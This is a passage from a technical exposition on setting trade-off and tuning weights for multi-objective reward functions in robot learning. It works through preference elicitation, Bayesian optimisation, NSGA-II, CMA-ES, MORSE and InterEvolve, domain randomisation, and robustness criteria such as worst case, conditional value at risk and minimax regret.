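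These results don't show which weights to use. Each question specifies the weights, so a person would have to judge, for example, which of two drives is better if safety counts for 70 percent and speed for 30. Someone who can do that reliably has already solved most of the problem. In the experiments, a script acted as the teacher and calculated each answer from the true reward. Each round used 3,000 answers, covering 300 pairs of behaviours under each of 10 sets of weights. The resulting policies, which take the weights as an input, performed about as well as policies trained on the true reward in most benchmark results, and better on a simulated highway. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can learn from perfect answers, but not how well it would learn from human ones.

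In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) ask less of people, who compare two behaviours without having to imagine a set of weights. A person can prefer one behaviour, call the two equally good, or call them incomparable because each is better in a different way. In their model, the probability of a clear preference depends on the sum of the differences across objectives, and the probability of an "incomparable" answer increases with the spread of those differences.

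Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with sensible limiting behaviour can make the fitting problem convex, so a program may stop at a local optimum, a fit that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. For the best overall fit, their bound on the error in the predicted answers shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. For a local optimum, the bound has an additional term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data.

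How much the answers reveal depends on the number of objectives. With two, the answers determine the objectives except for which is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well. For example, differences of (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) have the same sum and practically the same spread, so the model predicts the same answers for both, although the first makes two objectives worse and the second only one. The total score can still be identified, so the answers can be used to find the policy with the highest total even when they can't separate the objectives.

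The proofs assume that the number of objectives is known, that each objective is a weighted sum of known features, and that the comparisons are varied enough. The results on recovering the objectives also assume that people answer as the model describes. If the known features leave out something people care about, the method cannot give it a weight, however many answers it collects.

### Choosing from a range of finished policies

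People can also choose a trade-off after seeing the options, instead of setting weights first. Engineers train policies that cover the Pareto front, display the results, and let the people concerned pick a policy. Osika and colleagues point to psychological research suggesting that people often work out their preferences only when they face a choice. Choosing from a display therefore suits them better than stating weights in advance, and they don't need to think about units or ranges. They can also pick a compromise that lies in a dent in the front, if the engineers used a method that can find one.

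But the display soon becomes crowded. Osika and colleagues note that a problem with five objectives can have hundreds of solutions, and that people can consider only a limited number of dimensions at once. Grouping similar policies shortens the list, but whoever does the grouping then influences the choice.

A less visible problem is that every result on the display comes from the simulated conditions. Take the speed-picking robot again, with k as the floor's failure rate. Its manager sees the first three columns of this table:

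| Speed | Time per crossing | Failures per 1,000 crossings in simulation (k = 0.05) | Failures per 1,000 crossings on the slippery floor (k = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 200 | 1,600 |

The manager picks a speed of 1. The robot keeps that speed on the slippery floor and fails eight times as often as the display showed.

The manager's choice of a speed of 1 is still informative on the slippery floor. By rejecting a speed of 2, the manager accepted 0.5 more units of time per crossing to avoid 0.15 failures, so avoiding a failure must be worth at least 3.3 units of time. By rejecting a speed of 0.5, the manager declined to spend 1 more unit of time to avoid 0.0375 failures, so avoiding a failure is worth at most 26.7. On the slippery floor, slowing down from 1 to 0.5 adds 1 unit of time and avoids 0.3 failures, which is worthwhile if avoiding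 a failure is worth more than 3.3 units of time. The manager's preferences therefore favour the slower speed. Engineers lose this information if they save only the chosen policy, so they should also record which alternatives the manager rejected, with the crossing time and failure rate of each.

### How precise the weights need to be

Eliciting weights carefully may be unnecessary if rough weights work just as well. The best-known evidence that they can comes from psychology. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how the University of Oregon's psychology faculty would rate 111 of its graduate students, using each student's entrance examination score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college. Weights fitted to half the students gave predictions that correlated 0.38 with the ratings of the other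 half. When Dawes put the predictors on a common scale and weighted them equally, the correlation was 0.48. The correlation for the admissions committee's own judgements was 0.19, though that figure comes from just 23 students.

Fitted weights partly reflect chance variation in the sample, and Dawes reports that they need about 15 to 20 observations per predictor before they outperform equal weights on new data. Equal weights still rely on expertise, because someone has to pick relevant variables and know whether more of each is better or worse. Dawes argues that people are good at this but bad at combining the variables. In several studies he cites, a linear model of an expert's judgements predicted outcomes better than the expert did, probably because it applied the same weights every time. This is one reason to infer weights from comparisons, since the inferred weights may be more consistent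 than the answers they came from.

Dawes's evidence is about prediction and may not apply to control. Predictors such as students' grades and test scores tend to rise together. If two standardised predictors have a correlation of 0.5, equally weighted totals correlate at 0.98 with totals weighted 2 to 1, so the exact weights hardly matter. Among policies on a Pareto front, however, a gain on one objective usually means a loss on another. If the correlation between two objectives is −0.95, the two sets of totals correlate at only 0.43, and the weights largely determine which policy ranks first.

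A learning system also searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, whereas an admissions formula only ranks the students who apply. If a rough weight gives some bad behaviour a high score, the search may find it. Equal weights are particularly hard to justify as tuning weights. For example, a designer would have had no reason to expect the lopsided weights on food and novelty that worked for Sorg and colleagues' foraging bird.

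Dawes's result carries over best where the objectives mostly improve together, as smoothness, comfort and low wear may do, or where engineers have little data. A search that adjusts six weights on 20 simulated disturbances has only about three runs per weight, so it could easily fit the peculiarities of those runs. The threshold of 15 to 20 doesn't apply directly, because simulated runs aren't regression data, but engineers can check whether the search helped by comparing the tuned weights with equal weights on new disturbances.

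## Searching for weights in simulation

If nobody can say what a tuning weight should be, a program can look for a good value by trial and error in a simulator. Eight weights with ten possible values each make 100 million combinations, and a single trial can take from seconds to hours, so the program can't try them all. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose what to try next.

### Two loops and a separate yardstick

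As with the speed-picking robot, an outer loop proposes weights w, and an inner loop trains a policy with them or runs a planner that uses them. A yardstick J scores the resulting behaviour. Formally, the outer loop looks for the w that maximises

J(π_w), where π_w is the policy π that maximises w₁V₁(π) + … + w_dV_d(π)

The search has to score each candidate weight with a measure separate from the weighted sum. For example, the speed-picking robot's planner minimises 1/v + w·v². If the search scored each w by that same formula, it would reduce w to zero, because a smaller penalty always gives a smaller total, and the robot would drive as fast as it could. The search settled on w = 0.5 only because it scored the robot on time and failures, counting each failure at the full 10.

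An automated search still depends on people's preferences, because someone has to choose how to score the results. That means deciding what counts as success, or how much slow walking is as bad as one fall.

### Eight weights for a walking robot

Yeganegi, Khadiv and colleagues (2020) used such a search in *Robust walking based on MPC with viability guarantees*. Their simulated humanoid robot, 1.37 metres tall and weighing 41 kilograms, had to walk at a given speed while random forces pushed it. A planner runs ten times a second, treating the body as a simple pendulum, and works out how the robot's centre of mass should move and where its feet should land over the next two steps. A second controller, with a full model of the body, turns the plan into joint torques 100 times a second.

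The planner minimises a weighted sum of four penalties:

- α multiplies the deviation from the desired walking speed.
- β multiplies the distance between the middle of the supporting foot and the point where the pressure under it is centred.
- δ multiplies the distance between the planned footsteps and those of a robot stepping on the spot.
- η multiplies a measure of how hard it would be to come to a stop at the end of the plan.

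Each penalty has one weight for the forward direction and one for the sideways direction, which makes eight weights, each between 0 and 1000.

These are tuning weights. The planner's pendulum model has no computing delay or motor friction, but the simulated robot had a delay of 25 milliseconds and motors with friction and inertia. A larger β keeps the pressure away from the edge of the foot, which leaves a margin for everything the model leaves out. If β is too large, the robot can't walk fast and may lose its balance.

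Each run is scored on tracking error, the squared difference between the robot's actual and desired velocity, added up over the run. If the robot falls, the run ends and gets a penalty. The penalty is smaller for later falls but always larger than the worst tracking error of any run without a fall, so a run with a fall scores worse than any run without one. When scores are averaged over many runs, though, better tracking in the other runs can still make up for a fall.

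Yeganegi and colleagues drew 50 random pushes, each lasting 0.2 seconds, with forces between −80 and 110 newtons forward and between −45 and 35 newtons sideways. They tested every candidate set of weights on the same 50 pushes and scored it by averaging over the 50 runs.

### Bayesian optimisation

To choose the candidates, they used Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems in which each evaluation is expensive. It works as follows:

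1. Score a few sets of weights.
2. Fit a surrogate model to the scores, meaning a cheap statistical approximation of the yardstick. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which predicts a score for every untried set of weights and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Apply an acquisition rule, which picks the next candidate by weighing good predictions against high uncertainty.
4. Simulate that candidate, add its score to the data and return to step 2.

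Different acquisition rules can pick different candidates. Suppose the lowest cost so far is 6, and the surrogate predicts a cost of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5 for candidate A, and 8 with a standard deviation of 3 for candidate B. A rule based on the probability of improvement picks A, which has a 50 percent chance of a cost below 6, compared with 25 percent for B. A rule based on the expected size of the improvement picks B, for which it is 0.45, compared with 0.20 for A. A third rule subtracts the standard deviation from the predicted cost and picks the lowest result, which is also B, at 5 compared with 5.5 for A. Yeganegi and colleagues used software that combines these three kinds of rule probabilistically.

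Yeganegi and colleagues started their search with velocity weights of 1 and all other weights at 1000. After 13 candidates, or 650 simulated runs, the score had nearly stopped improving, and the weights found by then kept the robot upright through all 50 pushes. For comparison, they also made 16 attempts to find good weights by hand. Where this table gives two numbers, the first is the forward weight and the second is the sideways weight. A single number applies to both directions.

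| Weights | Speed (α) | Foot pressure (β) | Footsteps (δ) | Stopping (η) | Falls in 50 runs | Tracking cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand 1 | 1 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 3 | 38.2 |
| Hand 2 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 5 | 35.6 |
| Hand 3 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 29.4 |
| Hand 4 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 3 | 23.8 |
| Hand 5 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Hand 6 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 1000 | 0 | 25.3 |
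| Hand 7 | 1 | 100 | 30 | 1000 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Hand 8 | 1 | 100 | 10 / 30 | 1000 | 3 | 11.7 |
| Hand 9 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 1000 | 13 | 3.6 |
| Hand 10 | 10 | 1000 | 30 | 1000 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Hand 11 | 10 / 1 | 100 | 30 | 1000 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Hand 12 | 100 / 1000 | 700 | 500 | 100 / 500 | 22 | 4.2 |
| Hand 13 | 100 / 50 | 100 | 50 | 1000 | 9 | 2.1 |
| Hand 14 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 1000 | 11 | 4.7 |
| Hand 15 | 200 / 10 | 500 | 500 / 50 | 1000 | 7 | 3.3 |
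| Hand 16 | 250 | 700 | 500 / 100 | 1000 | 23 | 2.6 |
| Tuned, 13 candidates | 999 / 1 | 833 / 716 | 134 / 312 | 0 / 1000 | 0 | 5.1 |

Only two of the hand-set vectors avoided falls, and the lower of their tracking costs was 18.5, more than three times that of the tuned weights. With seven other hand-set vectors, the robot tracked the speed more closely than with the tuned weights, but it fell between 6 and 23 times with each. Those seven tracking costs may also be misleadingly low, because a run that ends early in a fall has less time to accumulate error.

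The hand tuning covered only a small part of the range of possible weights. All 16 attempts gave foot pressure the same weight in both directions, and none gave forward speed more than 20 times the weight of sideways speed, whereas the ratio the program found was 999 to 1. A more patient expert might have found weights as good, but the program used fewer attempts and needed no understanding of walking.

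The search continued after the 13th candidate and found its best score at the 79th, with little further improvement. The weights, however, had changed a great deal:

| Weight | After 13 candidates (forward / sideways) | After 79 candidates (forward / sideways) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (α) | 999 / 1 | 470 / 20 |
| Foot pressure (β) | 833 / 716 | 319 / 900 |
| Footsteps (δ) | 134 / 312 | 443 / 81 |
| Stopping (η) | 0 / 1000 | 488 / 489 |

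The two solutions differ by more than scale. Relative to forward speed, the forward weight on footsteps was seven times as large in the second solution, and the forward stopping penalty went from no weight to slightly more than that on speed. The 50 pushes therefore don't determine the weights. Two planners with such different weights could respond quite differently to a stronger push or a slippery floor, and their nearly equal scores give little reason to prefer one over the other. The robot may work well with a wide range of weights, but two good solutions far apart don't show that those in between are good, and most of the hand-set vectors were bad.

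Yeganegi and colleagues do not report testing the tuned weights on new pushes, and the true fall rate could be above zero even though the robot did not fall in 50 runs. They left trials on a real robot to future work. They acknowledge that any change in the set of disturbances would require new simulations. In a separate experiment, they increased the delay, the motor friction and the motor inertia one at a time to find the most the robot could tolerate. The weights that tolerated the most differed depending on which one they increased.

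Tuning also couldn't make up for every weakness in the design. The planner corrects its starting point when a push leaves the robot in a state that is unrecoverable according to the planner's pendulum model. An alternative way of making that correction added two more weights. The same search method found weights for this version that let the robot track the speed well, but it still fell in 9 of the 50 runs.

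### Keeping falls and tracking apart with NSGA-II

If a search scores candidates with a single number, engineers must decide how heavily to weigh falls against tracking cost before it begins. A multi-objective evolutionary algorithm lets them postpone that decision. It scores each set of weights on falls and tracking cost separately, and returns a collection of solutions that cover the trade-off between them. NSGA-II, which dates from 2002, is one of the most widely used. Yeganegi and colleagues didn't use it, but their 16 hand-set weight vectors are a convenient example for showing how it ranks candidates.

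The first step is non-dominated sorting. The algorithm finds every vector that no other vector dominates. Here, numbers 7, 8, 11, 15 and 13, in order of increasing falls, make up the first front. The algorithm sets them aside and repeats the procedure on the rest. Numbers 4, 6, 9, 10, 14 and 16 form the second front, 3, 5 and 12 the third, and 1 and 2 the last. A vector in an earlier front ranks above any vector in a later one.

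Within a front, NSGA-II ranks vectors in sparsely populated regions higher, so that the final collection is varied. To measure crowding, it takes the gap between a vector's two neighbours on each measure, divides it by that measure's range within the front, and adds the results. For number 8, the neighbours are 7 and 11, so its crowding distance is 6/9 + 14.2/16.4, or about 1.53. Number 11 gets 0.96 and number 15 gets 0.47. The two ends of the front, 7 and 13, automatically rank highest. If there were room for only four vectors, NSGA-II would drop number 15.

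The algorithm then creates new candidates by picking parents by rank, mixing the weights of two parents, and making small random changes. After scoring the offspring, it sorts them together with the parents and keeps the best half. If one offspring were the tuned vector, with no falls and a tracking cost of 5.1, it would dominate candidates 7 and 8 and remove them from the first front. Candidates 11, 15 and 13 would stay because they track the speed more closely.

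NSGA-II works best with two or three measures. With many more, almost every candidate is better than every other at something, so nearly all of them end up in the first front and the sorting no longer guides the search.

### CMA-ES

Covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) optimizes a single score. It maintains a Gaussian distribution over possible weights instead of a population, with a mean m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C that describes the distribution's shape. In each cycle, it samples candidates from the distribution, ranks them by score, and updates m, C and σ (Pagliuca and Nolfi, 2018, *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*).

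A search over two weights might start with a round distribution that has a mean of (4, 4) and a step size of 1. The algorithm samples six candidates, and the best three, in order, are (5, 3.2), (4.6, 3.4) and (5.4, 2.4). These get 50, 30 and 20 percent of the influence on the new mean, which is (4.96, 3.1).

All three winners had a higher first weight and a lower second weight than the old mean, so the algorithm stretches the distribution in that direction. If the new covariance matrix is 70 percent the old one and 30 percent the pattern of the winners' steps, the correlation between the two weights goes from 0 to about −0.29. The next candidates will more often raise one weight while lowering the other. This helps with trade-off weights because a good value of one often depends on the value of another. The full algorithm also tracks the mean's recent moves and increases the step size if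 they keep going in the same direction.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so it works the same way whether the yardstick is a cost or the square of that cost. It also doesn't need derivatives. *Accelerating Evolutionary Strategy via Rao-Blackwellizing Realization of Uncertain Input* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2026) explains that evolution strategies in general aim to improve the average score of the candidates their distribution produces, and can estimate from the scores alone which way to shift the distribution. CMA-ES therefore suits yardsticks that jump, as the walking robot's does when a slightly different weight causes a fall.

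### How many weights and how many evaluations

The time one evaluation takes often determines which method is practical. If each evaluation requires training a policy for an hour, 80 evaluations take a little over three days on one machine, while 2,000 take 83 days.

Bayesian optimisation is the natural choice when engineers can run only tens or a few hundred evaluations. Yeganegi and colleagues consider it useful for about 20 parameters or fewer. With more parameters, the surrogate model has too few data points to predict much between them. The basic method also proposes one candidate at a time, so extra machines help mainly by running each candidate's pushes in parallel.

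CMA-ES can handle dozens or hundreds of weights but usually needs hundreds or thousands of evaluations. For eight weights, it samples about ten candidates per generation by default, and engineers can evaluate all ten in parallel. NSGA-II needs more evaluations because it searches for a whole Pareto front. A population of 100 over 50 generations takes 5,000 evaluations, which is reasonable for short simulations but impractical if each evaluation trains a large network.

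### Noisy scores

A candidate set of weights gets a score that depends on the random pushes in its runs. If the weights lead to a fall in 10 percent of runs, 50 runs will produce 5 falls on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. A candidate with 3 falls may therefore be no better than one with 5. Adding runs reduces the noise slowly, since it takes four times as many to halve the error in the estimated fall rate.

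Giving all candidates the same pushes is a remedy that takes less computation. Suppose each candidate's score has a standard deviation of 3 across pushes. If two candidates are tested on different sets of 50 pushes, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.6. If they are tested on the same pushes and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error drops to 0.19. Separate pushes would require 500 runs per candidate to reach that precision.

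The disadvantage is that the search can adapt to those particular pushes. If 100 equally good candidates have average scores that differ only by luck, with a standard error of 0.4, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.0 better than it is. Using the same pushes every time makes the scores repeatable but doesn't remove this bias, because the lucky candidate gets the same inflated score whenever the program checks it.

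Pagliuca and Nolfi recommend testing all candidates in a generation under the same conditions, so that the comparison is fair, but changing the conditions between generations, so that no candidate survives only because it suits one set. They cite evidence that changing the conditions every few generations can work better than changing them every generation. Surviving candidates should be scored again in the new conditions, and the final winner should be chosen by testing the leading candidates in conditions that none of them has met. In their own experiments, they evolved the connections of neural networks for balancing poles, racing cars and foraging in a swarm, rather than trade-off weights, but the statistical problem is the same. In those experiments, CMA-ES and two related methods did better than algorithms that evolve individual solutions.

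By this standard, Yeganegi and colleagues took only the first precaution. Like Pagliuca and Nolfi, they scored candidates by the average over all runs, though a search can instead use the worst run or some other criterion.

Engineers can also reduce noise by recording what happened in each run, such as the path a robot took, when they can observe it. An evolution strategy normally records only the score. Nakashima and Kobayashi prove that including this extra information can make the estimated direction of improvement less noisy. Their version converged faster than a standard evolution strategy on tasks ranging from simple functions to reinforcement-learning benchmarks.

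### Gradient steps and jumps in MORSE

A search that treats the inner loop as a black box gets one score from each training run. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, MORSE, that also calculates how a small change in the weights would alter the trained policy and, through it, the score.

The speed-picking robot shows how this works. At w = 4 it drives at v = 0.5. The planner has chosen this speed because the slope of its own cost, −1/v² + 2wv, is zero there. If w rises slightly, the speed has to shift to keep the slope at zero, at a rate of

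dv/dw = −2v / (2/v³ + 2w) = −1/24

On the simulator's average floor, the slope of the true cost at that speed is −1/v² + v = −3.5. Multiplying the two gives about 0.15, so raising w would raise the true cost, and the outer loop should lower w. At w = 0.5 the slope of the true cost is zero and the search stops. A neural network has many parameters instead of the single speed v, so the division requires inverting an enormous matrix. Xie and colleagues approximate the inverse with the first few terms of a series.

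Gradient steps only lead to the nearest peak, however, and the success rate can have many peaks as the weights vary. Xie and colleagues trained policies for a simulated two-legged walker with about 100 random sets of weights and found many local optima. In a task that combines balancing a pole with moving a cart to the right, gradient steps alone achieved an average success rate of 30 percent. Also resetting the weights at random after every five steps raised the rate to 50 percent, about as good as the best result of a grid search.

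MORSE makes these resets selective. When progress has stalled, it jumps to new weights with a probability equal to the current failure rate, so a policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time has a 20 percent chance of triggering a jump. It picks the new weights by sampling random sets and favouring unfamiliar ones. To measure unfamiliarity, it compares the outputs of two neural networks. The first has fixed random connections, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output for weights the search has already tried. If their outputs differ a lot for a new set, the search has probably not tried similar weights. After a jump, MORSE also resets most of the policy, because a policy that has settled into one way of moving explores too little to learn another.

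Xie and colleagues first tested the outer loop on 30 artificial functions of two weights, with a maximum score of 1 and a limit of 100 steps. MORSE averaged 0.873, compared with 0.659 for gradient steps alone and 0.496 for resets at fixed intervals, which kept abandoning good solutions. The jumps help, but the rule for choosing where to jump matters less. Choosing new weights at random, without the measure of unfamiliarity, gave 0.840, and the scores varied widely from run to run. A version with CMA reached 0.810, but it was at a disadvantage because it had only five candidates per batch.

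Xie and colleagues then applied MORSE to eight simulated robot tasks with between two and nine objectives. An episode counted as a success if the robot survived, reached its goal and stayed within limits on its movements. MORSE outperformed gradient steps alone and did about as well as weights that experts had tuned by hand. However, they had derived the success limits from policies trained with those hand-tuned weights, and in some tasks chose the limits so that such a policy succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. MORSE can therefore perform about as well as expert tuning once good limits exist, but an engineer with a new robot would first have to set those limits.

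The timing of the outer loop also matters. If MORSE evaluates the weights before the policy has finished adapting to them, it discards good ones. If it waits too long, it can try only a few within the budget.

Xie and colleagues tested whether weights found in one simulator work for training in another. They ran MORSE eight times on a simulated quadcopter, varying only the target's position, then used the resulting weights to train new policies in a simulator that also varied the quadcopter's mass and starting pose. These policies performed about as well as those trained with the hand-tuned reward, which is encouraging for engineers who want to search in a simple simulator and train in a more varied one. Because they trained every policy afresh in the harder conditions, the experiment doesn't show how a policy from the simple simulator would have performed there. It also doesn't show whether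 a search in the harder simulator would have found better weights.

### Tuning the constants of written rewards in InterEvolve

The searches described so far all adjust weights on a fixed list of objectives. Systems such as Eureka (2023) had a language model write and revise the reward function, but they had to train a new policy for every version. *InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a fixed controller for a humanoid robot, trained in advance on recordings of people handling objects. The controller can turn a new reward directly into behaviour, so testing a candidate reward requires only a batch of simulated runs.

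In InterEvolve, a language model writes a reward program that divides a task into stages, each with its own reward and a condition for moving on. For example, the program for putting a box on a table and letting go has two stages and seven constants. In the first stage, the reward is 1.460 for holding the box high, plus 0.440 times its speed towards the target, minus 0.212 times its overall speed. The second stage begins once the box is within 0.203 metres of the target. Its reward is 1.578 for taking the hands away, with penalties of 0.310 on the box's speed and 1.961 on the robot's. Like the walking robot's weights, these constants are tuning weights.

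The language model revises the structure, and CMA-ES tunes the constants of each version before the system evaluates it. Xu and colleagues call this tuning the inner loop because it runs inside the loop of structural revisions. For each version, CMA-ES tries four sets of constants in each of three generations, testing every set from 16 starting positions of the box, for a total of 192 runs. The system then compares the best new program with the current one on 64 other starting positions, three times each, and replaces the current one only if the improvement exceeds the noise. The final evaluation uses another 64 positions from the same range. These checks meet several of Pagliuca and Nolfi's recommendations and make it much less likely that a program wins by luck. A complete search takes about two hours on one graphics processor.

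A separate program scores each run against fixed criteria, such as whether the box ended up near its mark and the robot stayed upright, so the language model can't make a task easier by rewriting its yardstick. On eight types of task, the full system succeeded in 86.5 percent of runs. Xu and colleagues also measured what happens with parts of it missing:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human-written program, untuned | 8.0% |
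| Human-written program, tuned by CMA-ES | 18.0% |
| Language model's first program, untuned | 32.2% |
| Language model's first program, tuned by CMA-ES | 34.6% |
| Full system without CMA-ES | 51.6% |
| Full system limited to one stage per task | 44.7% |
| Full system with one starting position per candidate | 68.4% |
| Full system | 86.5% |

Tuning added only 2.4 percentage points to the language model's first program, but removing it from the full system lowered the result by about 35 points. The likely reason is that no choice of constants can fix a reward based on the wrong things, while a reward with the right structure can still fail if its constants are poor. Without tuning, the system would discard many good structures because of their constants. The version that judged each candidate from a single starting position used the runs it saved to try more candidates, but still did considerably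 worse.

Xu and colleagues also ran programs for kicking and pushing a box on a physical robot, but their figures on new conditions come from simulation. They applied the eight programs, all developed with one large box, unchanged to three other objects. The controller had handled these objects in its original training, so they were new only to the programs. Average success fell from 86.5 percent to 37.5 percent with a plastic box, 35.9 percent with a small box and 59.0 percent with a suitcase. The drop varied widely by task. Carrying at chest height worked as well with the suitcase as with the large box, at over 98 percent, but success at pushing the object to a mark fell from 100 percent to zero with all three objects.

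After Xu and colleagues adapted the programs to each object by hand, the averages rose to between 78.5 and 88.7 percent. The controller could therefore already do most of these tasks, but the original rewards did not suit the other objects. The final evaluation could not have revealed this because all 64 of its new starting positions used the large box.

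## Allowing for uncertainty during the search

InterEvolve's reward programs, developed with one large box, often failed with other objects. Engineers can instead vary the conditions during the search, so that weights score well only if they work on many floors or with many boxes. They then have to decide which conditions to sample and how to combine the results into one score.

### Which disturbances to sample

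The simplest approach is to fix a range for each disturbance and sample within it, as Yeganegi and colleagues did with the pushes on their walking robot. Domain randomisation applies this idea to the simulator's own parameters. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new values for properties such as mass, friction and sensor noise. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the result as a family of simulators and looks for the policy π with the highest average return across it:

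J(π) = E[return of π in simulator ξ], with ξ drawn from the distribution ρ

Here ξ is one set of simulator parameters. A search over weights can score each candidate the same way, using the policy those weights produce.

A policy trained like this should work on the real system if the ranges cover the real parameters, according to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025). But this coverage is not guaranteed, as *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out.

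*Physical AI* (2026) notes that even a range that includes the real value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value. Suppose the speed-picking robot's simulator uses k = 0.05 in 99 runs out of 100 and k = 0.4 in the other. The average k is 0.0535, so a search for the lowest mean cost raises the weight from 0.5 to only 0.535, and the robot drives about 2 percent slower. It would still be far too fast on the slippery floor, even though the simulator included that floor.

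Some combinations of values are impossible. For example, the friction that holds an object still can't be lower than the friction once it slides. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a standard routine that draws the two values independently, then lowers the sliding friction to match if it is higher. If both have the same range, half of all draws have two equal values, so the sample represents real surfaces poorly.

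Latin hypercube sampling spreads a small sample more evenly. To draw 50 sets of parameters, it divides each parameter's range into 50 equal slices and uses every slice once. The sample then covers every part of each range, though not every combination of slices.

Random sampling can easily miss the most harmful disturbance, so some engineers search for it. A second optimiser finds the disturbance within set limits that most harms the current candidate. The engineers add it to their sample, search for weights again, and repeat until the second optimiser finds nothing worse. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) selects worst-case scenarios adaptively in the design of chemical processes. Such adversarial selection can find a rare combination with few simulations, but the outcome depends heavily on the limits. For example, the second optimiser always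 sets k to its upper limit, whether that is 0.4 or 0.8.

Sometimes nobody can give probabilities. *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (Eker and Kwakkel, 2017) uses the term deep uncertainty for situations in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes. Osika and colleagues explain that researchers then list possible states of the world, called scenarios, without ranking them by likelihood. A company that sells a robot without knowing where its customers will use it faces similar uncertainty.

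### From many outcomes to one score

Suppose the speed-picking robot may have to work on an easy floor with k = 0.05 or a slippery one with k = 0.4. Its cost at speed v is 1/v + 0.5v² on the easy floor and 1/v + 4v² on the slippery one. The lowest cost is 1.5 on the easy floor, at v = 1, and 3 on the slippery one, at v = 0.5. No single weight achieves both, so the choice of weight depends on the criterion.

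If nine floors out of ten are easy, the average k is 0.085 and the weight with the lowest mean cost is 0.85. That weight gives a cost of 4 on the slippery floor, a third more than necessary. If the two floors are equally common, the weight with the lowest mean cost is 2.25.

**Worst case.** This criterion picks the weight whose highest cost is lowest. The slippery floor is more expensive at every speed, so the easy floor has no influence and the weight is 4. On the easy floor the robot then has a cost of 2.125, which is 0.625 more than necessary. The weight would be the same if only one floor in a million were slippery. (The worst case can also be taken over users' preferences instead of floors.)

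**Conditional value at risk** is the average cost over a chosen share of the worst runs, such as the worst 20 percent. If nine floors out of ten are easy, slippery floors make up half of that 20 percent. The average k within it is 0.225, so the weight is 2.25. If engineers count only the worst 10 percent, all of those runs are on slippery floors and the weight is 4, as in the worst case. If they count every run, they get the mean again.

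**Minimax regret.** At speed v, the robot's regret on each floor is:

- easy floor: 1/v + 0.5v² − 1.5
- slippery floor: 1/v + 4v² − 3

The criterion picks the weight whose largest regret is smallest, without using probabilities. Between v = 0.5 and v = 1, driving faster reduces the regret on the easy floor and increases it on the slippery one, so the best speed is where the two regrets are equal. Setting them equal gives 3.5v² = 1.5, or v ≈ 0.65, and w = 1/(2v³) ≈ 1.78. The regret is about 0.24 on both floors, and lower on any floor with k between 0.05 and 0.4.

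**Share of scenarios that meet a threshold.** Planners also call this the domain criterion. Suppose the cost must not exceed 2. The robot's costs on the two floors are 1.85 and 3.11 at v = 0.6, and 1.91 and 10.87 at v = 1.6. Both speeds meet the threshold on one floor, so both score 50 percent, because the criterion ignores how far a cost exceeds the threshold. It is most suitable when the threshold has a meaning of its own, such as a legal limit.

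| Criterion | Weight | Speed | Cost on the easy floor (lowest possible: 1.5) | Cost on the slippery floor (lowest possible: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 90 percent easy floors | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.54 | 4.00 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 20 percent | 2.25 | 0.61 | 1.83 | 3.12 |
| Worst case | 4 | 0.50 | 2.13 | 3.00 |
| Minimax regret | 1.78 | 0.65 | 1.74 | 3.24 |

If engineers add more slippery floors to the sample, the mean, the conditional value at risk and the share of scenarios all change. These criteria therefore treat how often a floor appears in the sample as its probability, even if the engineers say they don't know the probabilities. The worst case and minimax regret depend only on which floors are in the sample, not on how often they appear, but a single extreme run can determine the result. Conditional value at risk has a milder form of the same problem because it uses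 only the worst runs, for example five runs if it covers the worst 10 percent of 50.

Minimax regret also requires knowing the best possible result in each scenario. People rarely know this in complicated problems, so Eker and Kwakkel's formula uses the best value that any of their candidates achieved. Finding a better candidate later would increase the regret of the others and could change which of them ranks first.

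With several objectives, engineers must also decide whether to apply the criterion to each objective or to the weighted total. Suppose a policy's time and failure costs are 8 and 2 on one floor and 2 and 8 on another. Its worst total is 10, since the costs add up to 10 on both floors, but its worst time cost and worst failure cost are both 8, which add up to 16. A policy with costs of 6 and 6 on both floors scores 12 by either method, so it is the better choice only if engineers take the worst cases before adding up the costs. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) compares the two orderings and finds that they begin to differ only as the range of possible conditions grows.

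These calculations cover only the listed floors. Suppose the robot meets a floor with k = 0.8, where the lowest possible cost is 3.78. With the minimax-regret weight of 1.78, its cost is 4.96, so the regret is 1.18, almost five times the previous maximum. If engineers add this floor to the list and repeat the calculation, the minimax-regret weight rises to about 2.98 and the largest regret to 0.47. The worst-case weight rises to 8, which adds 1.10 to the cost on the easy floor.

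Minimax regret also doesn't protect against a mechanism that the search leaves out. On the floor where people bump into a slow robot, the weight it selects gives a cost of 12.4, about twice the lowest possible.

### Three methods for deep uncertainty

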